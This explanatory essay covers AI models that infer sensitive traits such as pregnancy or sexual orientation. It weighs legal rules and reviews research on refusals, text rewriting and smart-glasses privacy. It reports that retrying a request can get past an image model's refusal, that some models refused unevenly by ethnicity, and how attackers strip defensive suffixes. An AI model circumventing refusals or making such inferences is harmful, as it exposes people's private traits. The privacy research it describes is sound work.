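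A rule about use would forbid the shop from refusing a customer instalments because it believes she is pregnant, however it came to believe that. It would also protect a customer whose stomach bug was mistaken for pregnancy. The rule would apply whether or not the shop knows her name, and whatever the assistant was designed to do. The customer would have trouble noticing a breach, and so would outside testers, since the refusal comes a month after the chat. An auditor with access to the payment software could find it in an afternoon by comparing instalment decisions for customers whose summaries mention pregnancy with decisions for the rest.

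| What happens | Rule about data (delete within a day) | Rule about inference | Rule about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant suggests elastic-waisted trousers | Allowed | Forbidden, but hard to prove | Allowed |
| The summary "may be expecting" stays on her account | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Her brother, who shares the account, reads the summary | Prevented after a day | Prevented | Not covered |
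| The shop runs a better model over old chats | Prevented | Forbidden | Covered only if somebody acts on the result |
| The payment software withdraws instalments | Prevented | Prevented | Forbidden |

The row about her brother is the best argument against relying on equality law and other rules about use, because no organisation has made a decision about her. The last row supports relying on rules about use, although all three kinds of rule would work there. The rules about data and inference prevent this refusal only if the shop obeyed them a month earlier, but the rule about use applies even if the shop broke them.

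### When nobody designed the system to guess

Rules about inference suited older, purpose-built models better. Target's statisticians built a model specifically to find pregnant customers, so its purpose was easy to establish. This is harder with a general model, which has no separate pregnancy component. A shop can truthfully say that its assistant is for customer service, as can the model's developer in saying that the model is for almost anything.

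Several laws still depend on purpose, including the AI Act's rules on biometric categorisation and California's right to limit the use of sensitive information. A test based on what a model can infer would instead cover too much, because every good general model can guess that a customer is pregnant. A test based on what the data could reveal would also cover too much if a regulator applied it strictly, because a shop would need explicit consent to discuss ordinary products such as washing powder.

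The strict rules would be more workable if they applied when a guess leaves the conversation, that is, when somebody stores it, passes it to another person or system, or bases a decision on it. At that point there is something to inspect and somebody to hold responsible. The shop chose to save free-text summaries about its customers and feed them to its payment software, even though it did not choose to look for pregnancies. This test would still allow the trousers suggestion, which seems right only in the ordinary case where the customer alone sees it and can ignore it, since on a shared screen it could expose her.

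Telling an assistant not to guess sensitive traits is sensible but unreliable. To avoid hinting at a pregnancy, the assistant first has to recognise the signs of it, and assistants in the InferPriv tests often revealed traits despite instructions to protect privacy.

### What a ban on inference would cost

A general ban would also stop inferences that help people. An auditor checking a lender for ethnic bias needs ethnicity labels, just as Meta did for its housing adverts. An audit can tolerate errors that would be indefensible in a decision about one person. Suppose that 90% of the people labelled as belonging to each of two groups really do, and that the errors have nothing to do with who gets a loan. If the lender approves 70% of one group and 60% of the other, the auditor will see

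(0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60) − (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 60) = 69 − 61 = 8 points

The true gap is 10 points, and an auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it. She doesn't need to know any particular borrower's ethnicity and can delete the labels once she has the totals.

If inferring age were banned, websites that check age would have to ask for identity documents, so adults would have to reveal their names rather than just be sorted into an age band. A ban on health inference would have the most serious drawback, because it would rule out tools like the Danish hospital model. That model's score could save a patient if a nurse acts on it, though it could harm the same patient if a life insurer used it.

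These exceptions all depend on who holds the result and what they do with it, so a ban with enough exceptions to be tolerable would be close to a rule about use. The case for an outright ban is much stronger where no good use exists. It is hard to think of a good use for software that guesses from a stranger's face whether he is gay, and the guesses would mostly be wrong in any ordinary population. Society loses very little from a short list of banned inferences like the AI Act's.

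A broad ban would also outlaw the most promising way of protecting people's writing, because that method works by guessing their traits.

### Models that refuse

Developers can train a model to refuse to guess sensitive traits. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested such refusals in an image model from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI, using AI-generated faces. Both models consistently refused to say from a single picture whether someone was gay. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, the Gemini model refused 92% of the time and the OpenAI model 91%.

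The models that refused to label people mostly complied with a closely related request. Datta and colleagues took 1,002 faces and asked the models to make each person look gay or straight, in combination with one of four ethnicities. OpenAI's model refused about 24% of the 8,016 requests even after five attempts, and Gemini refused only five requests. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones, and these were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models apply a consistent stereotype of what gay people look like, even though they decline to use it to label anyone. Somebody could train their own classifier on such pictures. It would detect the stereotype rather than anyone's orientation, but an employer or a police force might use it anyway.

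OpenAI's model also sometimes refused a request and then granted the identical request on another try, so repeating a request can get past a refusal. Refusal rates can also differ between groups. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six models that interpret images, found that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time when the person pictured was Asian and 49% when they were Middle Eastern. Four of the other models, including GPT-4o mini, refused at most about 2% of the time for any group.

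Refusing a task does not remove a model's ability to do it. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on pictures and documents about invented people, with questions that required linking facts about the same person. GPT-5 refused 45% of these tasks but got 91% of the rest right. Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 1% and got 88% of the rest right. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 30% when it reasoned briefly to 68% when it reasoned at length. At the medium reasoning setting, it refused 56% of the Chinese tasks and 43% of the English ones.

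The way researchers score privacy can build in the view that identification is the graver act. Sun and colleagues define the risk from an input x as

R(x) = λ if the model links the traits to the target person, and ε if it does not

where ε is far smaller than λ. By this measure, the label "probably pregnant" on an anonymous forum account would count for almost nothing, and a developer who used the score to improve a model would gain little by teaching it not to make such guesses.

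Refusal is useful against casual misuse, such as a user who uploads a colleague's photograph to a commercial chatbot. It does little against an organisation that can download a model that rarely refuses. It is also weaker for text than for faces. A request to guess an author's age or home town looks harmless and seldom triggers a refusal, according to *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. Refusal could not have helped in the shop, because nobody asked the model a question it could have refused.

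### Rewriting the text before posting it

Writers can try to remove the clues from their own text. Standard anonymisation tools replace names, dates and places with blanks, which would not have helped the Melbourne commuter, because he revealed his city by mentioning a hook turn. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, therefore use one model to guess the writer's traits and explain its reasoning, and a second to edit whatever the first relied on. They repeat this until the first model finds nothing or they reach a set number of rounds.

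The researchers tested this on 426 of the real Reddit profiles they had collected, with GPT-4 making the final guesses about the same eight traits as in their 2023 experiment. GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the labelled traits from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial masking tool from Microsoft had been applied. The new method reduced this to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. A model that edited the comments without the guesser's explanations did about ten percentage points worse after five rounds. The edits hid precise facts best. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the commenter's city in 1.3% of cases but the country in 46%.

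Fifty people compared samples of the rewritten texts with the originals. They scored the rewrites 0.73 out of 1 for keeping the meaning, compared with 0.47 for the masked texts, and would have been willing to post 93% of the rewrites, compared with 37% of the masked texts. This is early work. The model that did the guessing is several generations old, and Staab and colleagues offer no guarantee against a stronger one. They also noticed that a model can still guess an attribute from a stereotype after good editing. For example, a comment about shades of lipstick may lead it to answer "female" even when all direct references to the writer's sex have been removed.

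Two methods from 2026 build on this one. *Stop Tracking Me!* includes a rewriting method called TRACE, which also shows the editor the words the guessing model attended to most. With GPT-3.5 as editor, TRACE cut GPT-4o's accuracy on invented comments from 71% to 28%, while the older method cut it to 39%. With GPT-4o as editor, the two methods were almost level on those comments (27% and 26%), though TRACE did better on the SynthPAI collection. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a better editor.

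The paper gives TRACE a score of 87 out of 100 for meaning and readability, but one of its own examples suggests that this is generous. In the original comment, a man in Montreal reminisces about his teenage obsession with James Bond, Sean Connery and the gadgets. The rewritten comment is about "famous movies" and "interesting settings", and places its author in an unnamed city. The guesser now wrongly answers "female", so the method has worked, but the comment has lost the details that would give people on a film forum a reason to reply.

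The other method in *Stop Tracking Me!* leaves the comment as it is and adds a string of characters to the end that makes a model answer "I cannot" when asked about the author. Against small open models, this cut the attacker's accuracy from around 50% to below 7%, and to below 5% when combined with TRACE. The text stayed about 98% similar to the original. However, editing the comment can undo much of this protection. On one version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 2% to 27% when the attacker deleted the last few characters of each comment, and on a version of Llama 3.1 it rose from 0% to 34% when the attacker had GPT-4o tidy the text first. Finding the string also requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and a writer cannot know which model an attacker will use.

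Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the Bond problem in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*. Their method first works out what a comment is for, such as telling a story or asking for advice. It then decides how much each trait may show, from no restriction to complete removal, and edits only the clues the comment can do without. The table compares it with the older method, which the researchers ran on the same model.

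| | Real Reddit comments: traits guessed | Real Reddit comments: meaning kept | Invented comments: traits guessed | Invented comments: meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65% | 1.00 | 61% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 41% | 0.79 | 50% | 0.73 |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 37% | 0.83 | 33% | 0.85 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 35% | 0.96 | 41% | 0.98 |

The new method keeps more of the meaning but hides less on the invented comments. The averages also conceal large differences between traits. On the real comments, correct guesses about location fell from 59% to 10%, but those about gender fell only from 89% to 73%, and those about income barely changed, from 74% to 75%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a worst-case limit on what somebody might infer.

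Rewriting should hide only what a message can do without, so it can't protect details the message needs. The woman on the cooking forum who asked whether a soft cheese was safe wanted an answer that depended on her pregnancy. A tool could change her question to whether the cheese contains raw milk, but it can't do the same for someone who needs to describe her symptoms. None of these tests covered pregnancy, other health conditions, religion or sexual orientation. Staab and colleagues left mental health and sexual preferences to future research. Rewriting also protects only new posts, and large archives of old Reddit comments are already in circulation.

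### Can people protect themselves by choosing what to write?

Consent rests on the idea that people can judge what they are giving away. Wang and Feamster tested that judgement with 240 adults in the United States in the summer of 2025. Each participant read four short comments from SynthPAI and rated, for each comment, how likely a model was to be able to infer each of eight traits. Only one trait could be inferred from each comment, but the participants did not know this. After seeing the answer, they tried to rewrite the comment to hide that trait.

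On average, participants spotted 48% of the traits that a model could infer, compared with the 40% expected from random answers. 8% of participants found all four, and 14% found none. They were best at noticing when a comment revealed a location (67%) and worst with occupations (21%), where they did well below chance. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely did. These results probably overstate people's ability to spot such traits, since participants had just worked through an example and knew there was something to find.

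The participants' rewrites blocked the inference 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT when given a simple instruction to hide the same trait. Rescriber, a tool that replaces personal details in prompts, blocked it 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% with vaguer words, and it found nothing to change in about a fifth of the comments. Most participants paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. One shortened a remark about an MBA opening doors in career and personal life by removing the mention of career but keeping the MBA. Another replaced the MBA with "my degree", which blocked the inference.

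Wang and Feamster also examined 124 rewrites in detail, choosing roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. The percentages below therefore don't measure how often a strategy works in practice, but they do show which strategies work better.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites that used it | Share of those that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
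| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding something misleading | 10% | 58% |

Agreeing to a privacy notice is a poor safeguard against inference. A customer who accepts that a shop will "process your messages to improve our service" has not agreed that it may conclude she is pregnant, because she could not have foreseen that inference. Even a perfectly informed customer could only consider what today's models can infer, while the shop might keep her messages and analyse them later with better models. Wang and Feamster conclude that protection should not depend on users' vigilance, and their results support this.

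Consent makes more sense when it concerns a particular conclusion. The shop's assistant could ask the customer whether she wants it to remember that she is pregnant, and save nothing if she says no or ignores the question. Washington State's law already requires roughly this for health information. But the question reveals the assistant's guess to her and anyone beside her, and a woman who is not pregnant may find it insulting. For most shops, it would be simpler not to save the guess.

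### People who never wrote anything

A passer-by has no text to rewrite and usually no chance to consent. If a stranger with smart glasses films a woman outside a clinic, a model's refusal protects her only if the stranger uses a model that refuses. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes small changes to photographs that cut the share of privacy questions three open models would answer from 77–94% to 14–25%. The models still answered about nine in ten ordinary questions. But somebody has to alter the picture before posting it, and the woman cannot do this to a stranger's recording. The method also relies on the internals of the model it is meant to block, and the three models were already old.

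The better technical protection is in the camera. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for smart glasses that covers every person it detects with a grey rectangle before any app can see the picture. It keeps an encrypted copy of the covered part, so that the person could later agree to its release. Software can recognise people by their build, clothes and walk, so blurring faces is not enough. With the rectangles in place, recognition software was right 10.9% of the time, about the same as chance (11.1%). The rectangles also hide skin, clothing and anything else about the body from which a model might infer a trait, but they can't hide that somebody was standing outside a clinic.

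An optional feature replaces each rectangle with an artificial person who makes the same movements, which weakens the protection. Software trained on the altered movements could still recognise 26% of people by their walk, down from 90%. To make the replacement plausible, the glasses guess each bystander's gender from their face and send that guess to a remote server. The woman outside the clinic might well object to being classified this way, even by a device built to hide her identity.

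All of this assumes that the maker builds in the protection and the wearer can't switch it off. Somebody who wants to film strangers can buy glasses without it, unless the law requires every maker to include it. A recording light is a weaker safeguard because, as Umair and colleagues note, it helps only if people notice it before the camera captures them. *SAGE* (2026), another paper on smart glasses, warns that protecting the data the glasses send does not replace visible recording signals, consent and retention policies, or controls on what the assistant may tell the wearer.

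Rules work best for a passer-by when they don't require her to do anything. A duty to immediately delete images and anything computed from them would have protected the shoppers in Cadillac Fairview's malls, and the EU's ban on inferring religion or sexual orientation from people's bodies applies whether or not she knows about the camera. A rule on how such inferences may be used would help her if a shop turned her away because of a guess based on its camera footage, but only if someone found out, probably a regulator with the right to inspect the system.
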